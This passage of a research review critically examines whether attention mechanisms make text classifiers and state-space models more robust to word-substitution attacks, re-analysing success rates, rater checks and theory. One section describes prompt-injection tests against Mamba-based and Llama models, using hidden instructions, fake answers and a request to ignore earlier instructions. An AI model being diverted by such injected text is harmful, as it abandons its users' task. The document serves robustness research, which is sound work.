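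How far this reduces the gap depends on what went wrong with the other texts. Suppose first that every altered review is still clear, but that some now express the opposite sentiment. Then 52.1% of the LSTM's flips are real errors, which lowers the attack's success rate against it from 78% to about 41%. The rate against BERT falls from 50% to about 34%, so the gap shrinks from 28 points to 6 or 7.

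Suppose instead that the spoiled reviews have no recognisable sentiment and the raters guess. If a share k of the texts is still clear, the raters match the label on k + (1 − k)/2 of all the texts. k is then 4% for the LSTM and 38% for BERT, and the success rates become about 3% and 19%. On this assumption, the attack found more genuine errors in BERT than in the LSTM.

Neither calculation estimates how robust the models are, because an attacker who rejected the spoiled texts could have kept searching and might have found better ones. Hsieh and colleagues also don't report human accuracy on unaltered reviews, so careless raters may account for some of the disagreement. Even so, the 79% and 52% clearly can't be treated as rates of genuine error.

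The constraint probably contributed to the difference in quality. It picks replacements by their effect on the attacked network's vectors, and Hsieh and colleagues conclude that distances in BERT's vectors reflect meaning better. The attacker could therefore judge meaning more reliably when attacking BERT than when attacking the LSTM. The synonym attack avoids this problem because it takes its candidates from the same list for all models. Its rates of 27%, 6% and 15% are the fairest comparison in the study, although nobody checked those texts by hand.

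### Entailment and translation

Hsieh and colleagues repeated the comparison on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. BERT's clean accuracy was 83.5% and the LSTM's was 76%. The success rates below are again for 100 examples that both models classified correctly.

| Attack | LSTM (%) | BERT (%) | Difference ± standard error (points) |
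|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym list | 63 | 56 | 7 ± 6.9 |
| Least-attended word | 57 | 53 | 4 ± 7.0 |
| Most-attended word | 78 | 54 | 24 ± 6.5 |
| Greedy | 95 | 75 | 20 ± 4.8 |

On MultiNLI, the greedy gap is about as convincing as on Yelp, but the synonym gap has shrunk to one standard error, so the attack most likely to preserve the correct label does not separate the models. The effect of pre-training also can't be separated from that of architecture here, because the BERT without pre-training never reached a satisfactory accuracy and Hsieh and colleagues left it out. They had no budget for a human check on this dataset either, which matters because a one-word change can easily alter whether one sentence follows from another.

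The remaining experiment tested translation from English into German. By changing up to three words, an attacker forced a chosen word into an LSTM translator's output for 27.5% of 200 sentence pairs, and into a Transformer's for 10.5%. Typing errors also hurt the LSTM more. Its BLEU score (overlap with a human translation) fell from 25.10 to 13.44, while the Transformer's fell from 34.90 to 26.02. These results agree with the other experiments, but Hsieh and colleagues trained the LSTM themselves and downloaded a pretrained Transformer, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

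All the Yelp and MultiNLI rates measure resistance to one changed word. An attacker who may change several words can greatly reduce the accuracy of nearly any of these classifiers. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to push almost all their models, including BERT, below 10% accuracy by changing fewer than a fifth of the words. Accuracies that low leave little room for a difference between two encoders.

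### A BERT that was guessing

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report much larger differences between models. They attacked BERT with TextFooler on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, with a success rate of 93.75%. Attacks on RoBERTa and Flan-T5, a Transformer that writes its answer as text, had success rates of 0%. They conclude that RoBERTa and Flan-T5 are far more robust than BERT.

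The BERT result comes from a model that hadn't learned the task. Before any attack, it classified 48 of 100 sentences correctly, about as many as random guessing would. The attack skipped the other 52 sentences, flipped 45 of the 48 and failed on 3. Perhaps Gidatkar and colleagues never fine-tuned their BERT on film reviews, in which case its last layer would still hold random values. Such a model's scores can be so close to the boundary between the labels that almost any change to a sentence flips its label. In that case, we can't learn anything from TextFooler's success about how a working BERT behaves.

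BERT can be vulnerable to adversarial attack even when it classifies most clean texts correctly. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, TextFooler attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time and reduced BERT's accuracy from 78.0% to 26.0%.

RoBERTa's perfect score has a similar weakness. Gidatkar and colleagues attacked the model with BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose replacement words, but RoBERTa had classified only seven texts correctly, so only those could be attacked. An attack with a true success rate of 35% would fail on all seven about one time in twenty. The model's clean accuracy is also uncertain, since one table gives 35% and another 20%. If 20% is right and the sample was the same 20 texts, the perfect score comes from only four texts.

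A model that gives nearly the same answer to every input would also combine low accuracy with total resistance to attack. No attack can change a constant answer, so the attack success rate would be 0%. The reported figures don't show whether RoBERTa or Flan-T5 did this, but a count of the labels they predicted would. All three models are Transformers, so the study can't show whether self-attention is more robust than recurrence.

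*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) reports that classical detectors of smishing (fraudulent text messages) nearly collapsed when attackers disguised characters or altered a message's structure. Two pre-trained multilingual Transformers, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, degraded far less. Again, the models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of self-attention, and pre-training alone might produce such a gap. Comparing the two Transformers is more useful, because it shows that higher accuracy on unaltered messages didn't bring greater robustness. XLM-RoBERTa was more accurate on those messages but lost more at the highest attack intensity in one of the tests, with a degradation score of 0.23 against mBERT's 0.15.

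### State-space models

Language models without attention now exist at sizes where they can compete with Transformers, and they offer a more current test than the LSTM. The best known are state-space models. Like an LSTM, such a model reads a text in order and carries a state h_t from word to word:

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

Here x_t is the vector of the current word and y_t is the output at that position. In the model S4, the matrices A, B and C stay fixed after training. In Mamba, A and B depend on the current word, so the model can keep some words and let others fade. Both models have to store all their information about earlier text in h. If A halves the state at each of six words, only 1/64 of the earlier contents remains. A Transformer can still attend to the original words.

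In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) tested S4, a BiLSTM, a convolutional network and BERT on IMDB film reviews, attacking them by swapping words for similar ones. They believe they were the first to test S4's robustness in text classification. S4 classified 88.1% of unaltered reviews correctly but did poorly under attack. The accuracy of the BiLSTM and the convolutional network fell from about 89% to below 3%, and BERT's fell from 92.1% to 10.3% under TextFooler.

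They then trained each model with a penalty that limits how much its output can change when its input changes. The table shows the resulting accuracy after attack, in per cent. PWWS and PSO are also word-replacement attacks, and they take their replacement words from dictionaries.

| Model with the penalty | PWWS | PSO | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 49.4 | 42.6 | 52.6 |
| BiLSTM | 76.8 | 84.3 | |
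| Convolutional network | 76.3 | 84.3 | |
| BERT | | | 90.6 |

S4 is 38 points behind BERT, but self-attention may not be the reason. BERT is pre-trained, whereas S4 started with only GloVe vectors, and Bouri and Saoud used different attack settings for BERT. S4 is also 27 and 42 points behind the BiLSTM, which has no self-attention either, so the lack of self-attention can't be the main reason for S4's low scores. The penalty may suit S4 less well.

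*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) compares a better-matched pair, the state-space model Mamba-2.8b and the Transformer Pythia-2.8b, which have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same data. The test is a reading task rather than classification in the usual sense. Each model reads the abstract of a scientific paper, an inserted phrase meant to disrupt its memory, and six other abstracts, then answers true-or-false questions about the first abstract.

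Without an inserted phrase, Mamba answered about 62% of the questions correctly. With one, it averaged about 55% across seven phrases. The drop is statistically significant for five of the seven. Pythia's accuracy didn't drop, but it had little room to, because it started at about 52% and guessing gives 50%.

Le Mercier and colleagues recognise this difficulty and add SmolLM3-3B, a Transformer that answered all the questions correctly without an inserted phrase and nearly all of them with one. However, its developers had trained it to follow instructions, and no Mamba model of similar size has had such training. Jamba, a much larger model that also follows instructions, resisted the seven phrases as well. It combines attention layers with Mamba layers, and seven eighths of its blocks are Mamba blocks. Its attention layers, size or instruction training may explain its resistance. Fine-tuning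 Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b on the same review dataset until both were accurate, then running the same synonym attack on each, would avoid most of these difficulties.

They also tested Jamba and two Llama models, which are pure Transformers, on sentiment analysis, spam detection and duplicate sentence detection. The attacker hides an instruction in the text to make the model do a different task, and may put a distracting phrase before it. This is cruder than swapping a synonym. The attack's success is scored from 0 to 1, and a lower score is better for the model.

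| Model | Instruction alone | With a fake answer in front | With all distractions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 0.490 | 0.713 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.403 | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.272 | 0.398 | 0.165 |

Le Mercier and colleagues compare the first and last columns. The combined distractions raise Jamba's score by half and the smaller Llama's by a quarter, but lower the larger Llama's. Le Mercier and colleagues take this as evidence of a weakness specific to state-space models. The middle column fits that reading less well. A fake answer, which makes the original task look finished, multiplies the score by 1.46 for both Jamba and the larger Llama, even though the larger Llama consists entirely of Transformer layers. Its score falls in the last column because the combination includes a request to ignore earlier instructions, which makes the attack less effective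 on this model. Jamba is the easiest of the three to divert in every column, even when the instruction stands alone, with no phrase in front to overwrite its memory.

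## Could the measured gain come from the attack rather than from attention?

Part of the measured gain probably does come from the attack. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), one attack on film reviews fooled an LSTM 37 percentage points more often than BERT. Another attack on the same two models, using synonyms from the same dictionary, produced a gap of less than 5 points. A test can exaggerate a model's robustness if the altered texts no longer match their original label, if the attack is better suited to the comparison model, or if the attacker has too little time or freedom.

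### When the altered text deserves a new label

If an attack reverses the real sentiment of a review, a classifier should change its answer. The attack success rate counts that correct change as an error, so a classifier that misses the reversal looks more robust. On a test with many such texts, models that ignore the changed words score better.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) argue in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that nearly all successful attacks on BERT are invalid. They fine-tuned BERT on Yelp reviews and on AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, and ran four word-replacement attacks on 1,000 test texts from each. TextFooler succeeded on 85% of the news items and 90% of the reviews. They then showed crowd workers 100 replacements from each attack, each in a short excerpt with the changed word highlighted,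 and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. For TextFooler, 24% of the replacements scored above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "somewhat agree", compared with 3% to 13% for the other three attacks.

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every replacement is acceptable. They estimate the share of valid attacks as

p(valid) ≈ Σ_i p(i) q^i

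where p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words and q is the share of acceptable replacements. With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, one that changes two words 5.8%, and one that changes three words 1.4%. Over all attacks, this comes to about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for the weakest of the four, so they conclude that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

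The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent, which they admit is not true. A bigger problem is that the workers judged meaning, not the label. Replacing "pizza" with "pasta" changes what a review says but leaves it just as positive, so the 96% can't be read as the share of texts whose label changed.

Xu and colleagues tested whether attacks change the sentiment that people read in a review. For each of three attacks, they asked raters for the sentiment of 50 short, altered Yelp reviews that had flipped the answer of their BiLSTM with attention. With the attacks strong enough to cut the classifier's accuracy to about 75%, raters still gave the original sentiment for 69% of the reviews altered by TextFooler. They did so for 57% with HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose the most damaging swap, and 33% with TYC, which uses gradients to find nearby replacement words. Raters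 gave the original sentiment for 86% of unaltered reviews, so some of the disagreement comes from the raters. Most of TextFooler's flips on these reviews seem to have been real classifier errors, while most of TYC's may not have been.

Stricter limits on the replacements remove many doubtful texts. Hauser and colleagues noticed that TextFooler compared each altered text with the version one step earlier, so small changes could add up. When they compared each altered text with the original instead, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. Higher similarity thresholds lowered the rates to 8% and 11%. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar drop of more than 70 points. But these low rates don't prove that BERT is robust, because strict thresholds also exclude some replacements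 that people accept. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) reports that the usual automatic constraints also miss many invalid replacements, so software can't do all of the checking.

Invalid texts distort a comparison most when one model receives more of them than the other, as the human ratings of Hsieh and colleagues' Yelp texts suggest.

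### Spammers don't have to preserve meaning

At least for filters, a good reply to Hauser and colleagues is that an altered text should have to keep its label, not its exact meaning. A spammer doesn't care whether the meaning changes, as long as the recipient can still follow the offer. The spammer can add a friendly sentence, misspell half the words or promise a different prize, and the message is still spam. If researchers discarded all such texts as invalid, they would discard much of what a filter has to catch. For a filter, researchers should instead ask raters whether they would still call the message spam.

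Visible edits can make a classifier look more robust than it is, as *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) shows with nine detectors of AI-written text. Earlier tests mostly altered the machine-written texts and compared them with unaltered human ones. Some detectors seemed to do better under attack, but this gain vanished when the human texts received the same alterations. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, detectors flagged up to 100% of altered human texts, apparently because they were responding to the alteration itself. Similarly, a spam filter that flags every garbled email would look robust in a test that garbled only the spam.

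### An attack can suit one model

A text that fools one network often fails to fool another, even one of the same type. Yuan and colleagues measured this with 63 classifiers, including LSTMs, convolutional networks and three models related to BERT. They attacked each model on 1,000 test texts, picked 500 texts that had fooled it, and gave these to the other models. The table shows the average percentage of these texts that fooled the second model, for AG News and the synonym attack PWWS.

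| Texts built against | Tested on LSTMs | Tested on convolutional networks | Tested on BERT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | 44.8 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| Convolutional networks | 34.3 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT models | 35.7 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

BERT models look much harder to fool than LSTMs when the texts are built against LSTMs (19.0% against 44.8%), but slightly easier to fool when the texts are built against BERT models (39.6% against 35.7%). Because the choice of source model can reverse the ranking, the spam filters' scores on texts built against the plain LSTM are a weak basis for comparing it with the LSTM with attention.

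Transfer also depends on properties other than the encoder. Yuan and colleagues varied one property at a time and compared the result with a baseline of two models that differed only in their random starting values. Under PWWS on AG News, changing whether the network reads words, parts of words or characters lowered transfer by 29 points. A different architecture lowered it by 20, different word vectors by 9 and a different depth by 7. BERT reads parts of words and most LSTMs read whole words, so some of BERT's resistance to texts built against LSTMs may come from that difference rather than from self-attention.

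Adversarial texts can also transfer to another model because the attack changed their sentiment. When Xu and colleagues tested their texts on BERT, those from TYC fooled it most often and those from TextFooler least often. But TYC's texts also kept their original sentiment least often, so BERT may have been right about many of them. TextFooler's texts may transfer less because it stops as soon as the attacked model changes its answer. This leaves the text just across that model's decision boundary, and another model's boundary may lie elsewhere.

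Direct attacks avoid the problem of transfer, but they can still work better against one model than another. Xu and colleagues ran HotFlip directly against their three classifiers, allowing at most one changed word. The convolutional network fell from 94.3% to 81.5%, a much larger drop than for either BiLSTM, and they conclude that convolutional networks are more vulnerable. Under TextFooler, however, the convolutional network stayed at about 87% on the same dataset whatever limit they set, while both BiLSTMs fell below 75%.

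Unlike most of Xu and colleagues' other tests, the HotFlip test did not fix the accuracy in advance. It also allows a comparison that the spam study lacks, between attention and plain averaging in otherwise similar networks. The BiLSTM that averages its states fell from 96.6% to 93.2%, and the one with attention fell from 96.8% to 92.5%, so the network with attention lost about one point more. The test set has over 20,000 reviews, so sampling error is small, but Xu and colleagues tested only one network of each kind and tuned the two separately. Still, the test attacked both networks directly and had the right pooling control, and attention brought no gain.

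### Letting the attacker adapt

A network may defeat TextFooler without classifying any better if its scores hardly change when the attack deletes a word, because the scores then don't show which words matter. A fair attacker would then need another way to find those words. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a similar case, in which changing the training temperature, a number that rescales the network's outputs before softmax, raised accuracy under four attacks. As a remedy, it tests recalibrating the scores before attacking. An attention layer could also change how confident a network is, so any test of attention should include the same check.

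Hauser and colleagues' own defence needs an adaptive test as well. They trained BERT on texts with randomly replaced words. To classify a text, they made eight variants of it, again with random replacements, and added up the model's outputs. This reduced the success rate of every attack they tried to below 5%. But they built the adversarial texts against the model without the eight variants and applied that step afterwards. They acknowledge that they don't know how the whole system would do against an attacker who could query it.

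The training half of the defence cut TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 90% to 30% without changing the architecture. The attacks had tended to replace words with rare ones. On AG News, the median word that TextFooler replaced occurred 736 times in the training data, and the median replacement occurred 18 times. An attack that relies on rare words gives pre-trained models an advantage, whichever encoder they have.

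### Effort, edits and chance

The gap that shrank from 37 points to less than 5 comes from the following comparison by Yuan and colleagues, which gives success rates in per cent. The replacement rules are a fixed list derived from other models, and the attacker applies them without querying the target. PWWS and the genetic search attack the target directly. PWWS replaces words one by one in order of estimated importance, while the genetic search keeps many altered versions of a text and recombines the best. All three could change at most 30% of the words.

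| Attack | AG News, LSTM | AG News, BERT | Film reviews, LSTM | Film reviews, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement rules | 75.9 | 33.0 | 95.3 | 58.3 |
| PWWS | 64.1 | 33.2 | 95.2 | 78.5 |
| Genetic search | 80.7 | 65.5 | 97.4 | 92.8 |

On AG News, the genetic search cut the gap that PWWS had left from 31 points to 15. It needed an average of 498 queries per text against BERT and 368 against the LSTM, so a limit of 200 queries would have hidden much of BERT's weakness. On film reviews, the remaining gap is small partly because the attack almost always succeeded, failing on only 7.2% of the texts against BERT and 2.6% against the LSTM. BERT leads in every row, but the size of its lead depends largely on the attack. A direct attack also isn't necessarily a strong one, since the fixed rules fooled the LSTM on AG News more often than PWWS did.

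A limited search can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which deals with search and ranking systems, a defence seemed to work much better against a small search than against a larger one. Query limits are realistic, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *SEP-Attack*, because real services may restrict or detect repeated queries. A low success rate under such a limit means that the model takes many queries to fool, and an attacker who can make more queries may still succeed.

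The limit on edits affects short and long texts differently. Xu and colleagues used HotFlip to change one word in film-review sentences averaging 22 words, which cut the accuracy of the BiLSTM with attention from 78.8% to 30.1%. On Yelp reviews averaging 34 and 82 words, accuracy fell by only 4 and 7 points. Length can't explain all of this difference, since the film-review classifier had far less training data and a lower clean accuracy. Some of its correct predictions probably had such small margins that any change would have reversed them.

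A small test by Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, shows how little a mild attack can establish. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on text messages, and it classified 98.75% of 558 test messages correctly. They then changed a few spam messages in fixed steps, writing "netw0rk" for "network", adding spaces and appending a phrase such as "Thanks for your time." The model didn't reclassify any message from spam to legitimate, and after the letter changes it caught one spam message it had previously missed.

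They rightly decline to conclude that such classifiers are broadly robust. They trained one network with one random seed, and they did not search for edits that would fool it. They also tested too few messages. Even if all ten had resisted, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang et al., 2023) describes models like BERT as easy to fool with a few chosen substitutions but good at coping with ordinary noise. The result on text messages fits that description.

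### A fair comparison

To test an attention layer, researchers would train the spam study's two LSTMs and the two missing controls, average and maximum pooling. All four versions need the same word vectors, vocabulary and training data. The scoring formula adds parameters (about 30,000 if it maps states of 300 numbers to 100), so the other versions should get an extra layer of about that size. To test self-attention, researchers would replace the LSTM with a self-attention encoder that has the same number of parameters and keep everything else the same, including how the text is split into words. Any pre-training should be the same for both encoders.

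Each version needs at least five training runs with different random seeds. If attack success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Researchers should report success rates on texts that all the networks classify correctly, and also after-attack accuracy on the full test set, which reflects differences in clean accuracy.

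Every trained network then gets its own direct attack. The permitted replacements come from one shared list, but the attacker may choose among them by gradients, scores or genetic search, and only the most damaging result counts. The search should continue until more queries stop helping, with success rates reported at intermediate query counts for readers who care about query limits. Testing adversarial texts transferred between networks is a useful addition if it is done in both directions.

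Finally, raters label both altered and unaltered texts without knowing which network each altered text fooled. A flip in the network's prediction counts only if most raters still give the text its original label. A language model could screen the texts first, but it also makes mistakes. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o classified 91.5% of unaltered film reviews correctly.

None of this would take much time or money. Xu and colleagues' TextFooler runs took about one second per short Yelp review, so attacking 1,000 reviews on each of 20 networks would take under six hours, although a genetic search would take longer. Hauser and colleagues paid 50 cents for five workers to rate one excerpt. At that price, checking 100 texts from successful attacks on each network would cost about $1,000, or somewhat more if the texts were whole reviews.

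## Why might attention limit or enlarge the effect of one changed word?

No one has yet run such a comparison, but the formulas for attention give some idea of what the result might be. An attention layer makes a classifier more sensitive to a few heavily weighted words and less sensitive to the rest, which may improve robustness to random edits but reduce it for targeted ones. A theorem by Hsieh and colleagues suggests that, in self-attention, changing one word has very little effect on the others. But the theorem covers only one of three routes by which a change can spread, and probably not the main one.

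### An attention layer with fixed weights

With an attention layer, the score for a label is z = Σ_i a_i v_i, apart from a constant. Here a_i is the weight of word i, and v_i is what the word's hidden state would contribute if it had all the weight. If word j changes while all the weights and all the other states stay the same, the score moves by

Δz = a_j Δv_j

In the review "I truly enjoyed my visit here", Hsieh and colleagues' LSTM gave "enjoyed" a weight of 0.528, compared with 0.167 under plain averaging, so the same change to that word's contribution moves the score 3.2 times as far. The other five words have weights between 0.055 and 0.130, so the classifier is less sensitive to each of them than it would be under averaging.

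This suggests that attention protects the model against edits at random positions, which mostly hit words with low weights, but exposes it to an attacker who targets heavily weighted words. This prediction comes from the formula, not from experiments, and it needs two qualifications.

A random edit has the same average effect with attention as with plain averaging. If every edit changes v_j by 1, the average change in the score equals the average weight, which is 1/n for any n weights that sum to one. Whether attention helps depends on how far the score is from the point where the label flips. If that distance is 0.1, editing any of the six words flips the label under averaging, but with attention only edits to "enjoyed" and "my" do. If the distance is 0.3, no single edit flips the label under averaging, but with attention an edit to "enjoyed" does. Attention therefore makes the classifier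 more robust to random edits of borderline texts but less robust to targeted edits of clearer ones.

A network that averages also depends on "enjoyed". In the earlier example with invented hidden states, the word supplied 89% of the combined vector with attention and 74% with averaging. An attacker who neutralises it removes most of the evidence from either network, so the factor of 3.2 overstates the difference between them. This fits Xu and colleagues' HotFlip test, in which the BiLSTM with attention lost only about one point more than the one with averaging.

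### When the weights move too

Replacing a word also changes its score s_j, and softmax then adjusts all the weights. For a small change, the two effects add up to

dz = a_j [dv_j + (v_j − z) ds_j]

The second part is large when the word's contribution v_j differs a lot from the weighted average z. Both parts are multiplied by a_j, so a word with a low weight still has little effect.

Replacing a word is rarely a small change. If a word has attention weight a_j and its replacement's attention score is higher by Δ, the new weight is a_j e^Δ / (1 − a_j + a_j e^Δ), provided the other scores stay the same. "Here" has the lowest weight in the review, 0.055, but a replacement with a score 3 points higher would get 0.54. An attacker who searches the vocabulary might find such a word. This seems to be uncommon, since replacing the least-attended word fooled the LSTM on 16% of reviews, compared with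 62% for the most-attended word.

In a recurrent network, a new word also changes the hidden states of its neighbours. Hsieh and colleagues show this by comparing the attention weights for the same review before and after the replacements that fooled the LSTM ("cello" for "my") and BERT ("jammed" for "enjoyed").

| Word | LSTM, before | LSTM, after | BERT, before | BERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
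| I | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.061 |
| truly | 0.093 | 0.064 | 0.228 | 0.238 |
| enjoyed (BERT: jammed) | 0.528 | 0.309 | 0.126 | 0.133 |
| my (LSTM: cello) | 0.130 | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| visit | 0.090 | 0.267 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| here | 0.055 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

"Cello" received little weight, but "enjoyed" lost two fifths of its weight and the weight of "visit" tripled. If only the score for "cello" had changed, softmax would have multiplied the other five weights by the same factor. The BiLSTM must therefore have carried the effect of "cello" into the neighbouring states, so this part of the damage comes from recurrence and not from the attention layer alone.

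BERT's attention weights hardly changed when "jammed" replaced "enjoyed", and Hsieh and colleagues take this as a sign of its robustness. But the attack flipped BERT's answer too, so stable weights don't guarantee a stable label. The two words received almost the same weight, so the flip probably came from the new word's vector, although one set of weights can't show what happened in all twelve layers.

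### The theorem on self-attention

Hsieh and colleagues consider one self-attention layer with a single head. Suppose the vector of word j changes by Δx, which has length at most δ. For any other word i, only one of its n scores changes:

s'_ij − s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Δx

Changing one word in a six-word text leaves 25 of the 36 attention scores the same. Of the other eleven, five belong to the unchanged words and six to the changed word.

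Their Theorem 1 says that the changes to the other words' scores are small on average if the word vectors point in all directions equally. If the vectors x_i follow a uniform distribution on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, then

E|s'_ij − s_ij| ≤ Cδ/√d

where C is the product of the norms of W_Q and W_K, which limits how much the two matrices together can stretch a vector. The result holds because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any fixed vector. Each coordinate of a random unit vector has a mean square of 1/d, so its average size is at most 1/√d. (The published proof uses the mean of a signed coordinate, which is zero by symmetry, but the mean square gives the stated result.)

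BERT's word vectors have 768 components. With C = δ = 1, the expected change is at most 1/√768, or 0.036, which would raise a word's weight by less than 4%. The theorem also limits the chance of a larger change, which is at most 36% for a change of 0.1 or more.

They contrast this with a simple recurrent network, where changing a word alters its own state and every later one. To check the idea, they measured how much the vectors inside each model changed under the constrained greedy attack, relative to the length of the original vectors. The average relative change was 0.83 for the LSTM and 0.56 for BERT.

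These figures are consistent with the theorem but don't test it. BERT was pre-trained and the LSTM was not, and the attack could change different words in each model, as it did with "cello" and "jammed". The attack also searches for replacements that keep the attacked model's sentence vector close to the original, so the ratios partly measure how well that search worked. Making the same replacements in the LSTM and in the BERT without pre-training would be a better test.

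### The routes that the theorem leaves out

A formula from Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, shows what is missing. When word j changes slightly, the output vector of another word i changes by about

a_ij V(x_j − m_i)(s'_ij − s_ij) + a_ij V Δx

where V is the matrix that turns word vectors into values, and m_i is the average of all the word vectors under the weights of word i. The score term, on the left, comes from the shift in weights. The value term, on the right, passes on part of the new word's content even if no weight changes. The output of the changed word itself has an additional own-row term, because its new query alters all n of its scores.

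Theorem 1 limits only the score term. In an example with six word vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, each vector has a weight of 1/6 and V leaves vectors unchanged. With the theorem's 0.036, the score term has a length of about 0.0055, while the value term has a length of 0.167, about thirty times as long. So under the theorem's assumptions, the value term is the main effect on the other words, and a higher dimension d does not reduce it.

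The score term can also be much larger in a real network. Castin and colleagues put the average length of the vectors entering BERT's first attention layer at about 15.5. If a replacement moves a vector of that length by 15.5, the theorem's limit with C = 1 rises from 0.036 to 8.7. BERT divides its scores by 8, which lowers the limit to 1.1, still enough to triple a word's weight relative to the others. This is an upper limit and depends on C, but it shows that 0.036 is a poor guide to BERT.

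Real word vectors aren't uniform either, because training gives related words similar vectors. One change can therefore align with many of them at once. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that a score may change a lot when a word's vector lies in an unfavourable direction. If all the vectors lay in that direction, the factor 1/√d would disappear and the limit would be 28 times larger for BERT.

An attacker can also choose the change after seeing the text, whereas the theorem assumes that Δx is fixed before the other words are drawn at random. Suppose the five other words have unit vectors at right angles to one another and the two matrices leave lengths unchanged. Moving the sixth word by 1 in the direction of their sum then changes each of their scores by 1/√5, or 0.45, which is twelve times the theorem's average. An attacker has to use words from the vocabulary, so this direction may not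 be available, but a search is likely to find a more damaging change than a random choice would.

The softmax function is less of a problem, because it can't turn a small change in the scores into a large change in the weights. A change in one score does change every weight in its row, because the weights must sum to one. But Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* that the change in the weights, measured as the length of a vector, is at most half the change in the scores.

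Later layers spread the effect further. The theorem assumes that only one vector has changed, which is true only at the input to the first layer. Hsieh and colleagues plot the changes in BERT layer by layer and find that they are concentrated in a few positions after the first layer, then gradually reach the whole sequence. This weakens the contrast with recurrent networks. In both kinds of network a change can reach every position, and its effect there depends on how large it is when it arrives. A recurrent network may shrink the change at each step, just as self-attention may give the changed word a small weight.

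### How fast the output can change

The Lipschitz constant of a function bounds the combined effect of all these routes. It is the smallest number K such that changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than K times that amount. If a classifier's score is 2 away from the point where the label flips and K is 4, no change to the word vectors shorter than 0.5 can flip the label. This holds however the attacker chooses the change, but replacing a word often moves its vector much further than the guarantee covers.

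Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard self-attention has no Lipschitz constant, meaning no fixed limit on how much the output can change relative to a change in the input, if the word vectors can be arbitrarily long. To illustrate, take three words whose vectors are the single numbers 0, 10 and −10, and let the score between two words be the product of their values. For the first word, all three scores are 0, so the weights are equal and the output is the average, 0. If its value moves from 0 to 0.1, its scores become 0.01, 1 and −1, and its output rises to 5.8. If the other two values were 100 and −100, the output would rise to almost 100. The rate of change grows without limit as the other two words move further apart.

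This jump comes from the own-row term, which Theorem 1 leaves out. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with guaranteed robustness, traces the problem to the attention score, where the input appears in both the query and the key.

In real Transformers, normalisation layers limit the length of the vectors, which makes the constant finite. Castin and colleagues show that for vectors of length at most R, the constant grows no faster than the square root of the text length n, apart from a factor that depends on R and the network's parameters. They also measured how fast the output can change around real inputs, using passages of up to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from *Alice in Wonderland* and AG News. For BERT, this rate grew roughly as n^(1/4), so quadrupling the text length made the output about 1.4 times as sensitive. On inputs that they constructed to be difficult, it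 grew as √n, so quadrupling the length doubled the sensitivity. In pre-trained GPT-2, it could grow even faster, apparently because longer inputs also had longer vectors.

These measurements allow all the word vectors to change at once, so they overstate the effect of changing one word. They also cover the outputs for all words, while a BERT classifier predicts the label from a single vector. They are more useful for identifying risky texts. According to Castin and colleagues, sensitivity can be especially high when a large share of the words give most of their attention to one other word. If the weights stay fixed and V leaves vectors unchanged, replacing one word in a 100-word text changes the combined output by 0.1 times the change in that word's vector when all weights are equal, and by 10 times that change when every word puts all its weight on the replaced word. A heavily attended word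 can therefore be a weak point in self-attention, as "enjoyed" is in the attention layer.

However, concentrated attention also makes the weights more stable. Yudin and colleagues give a bound that depends on how the weights are distributed. Softmax is most sensitive when two words each have half the weight, and its weights then change by up to half as much as the scores. If one word has nearly all the weight, or many words share it equally, small changes in the scores hardly change the weights, so an attacker has difficulty shifting attention gradually. But when one word has nearly all the weight, any change in its content passes through almost undiminished. Yudin and colleagues tested their bound on image models, so it is not yet clear how much this trade-off matters for text.

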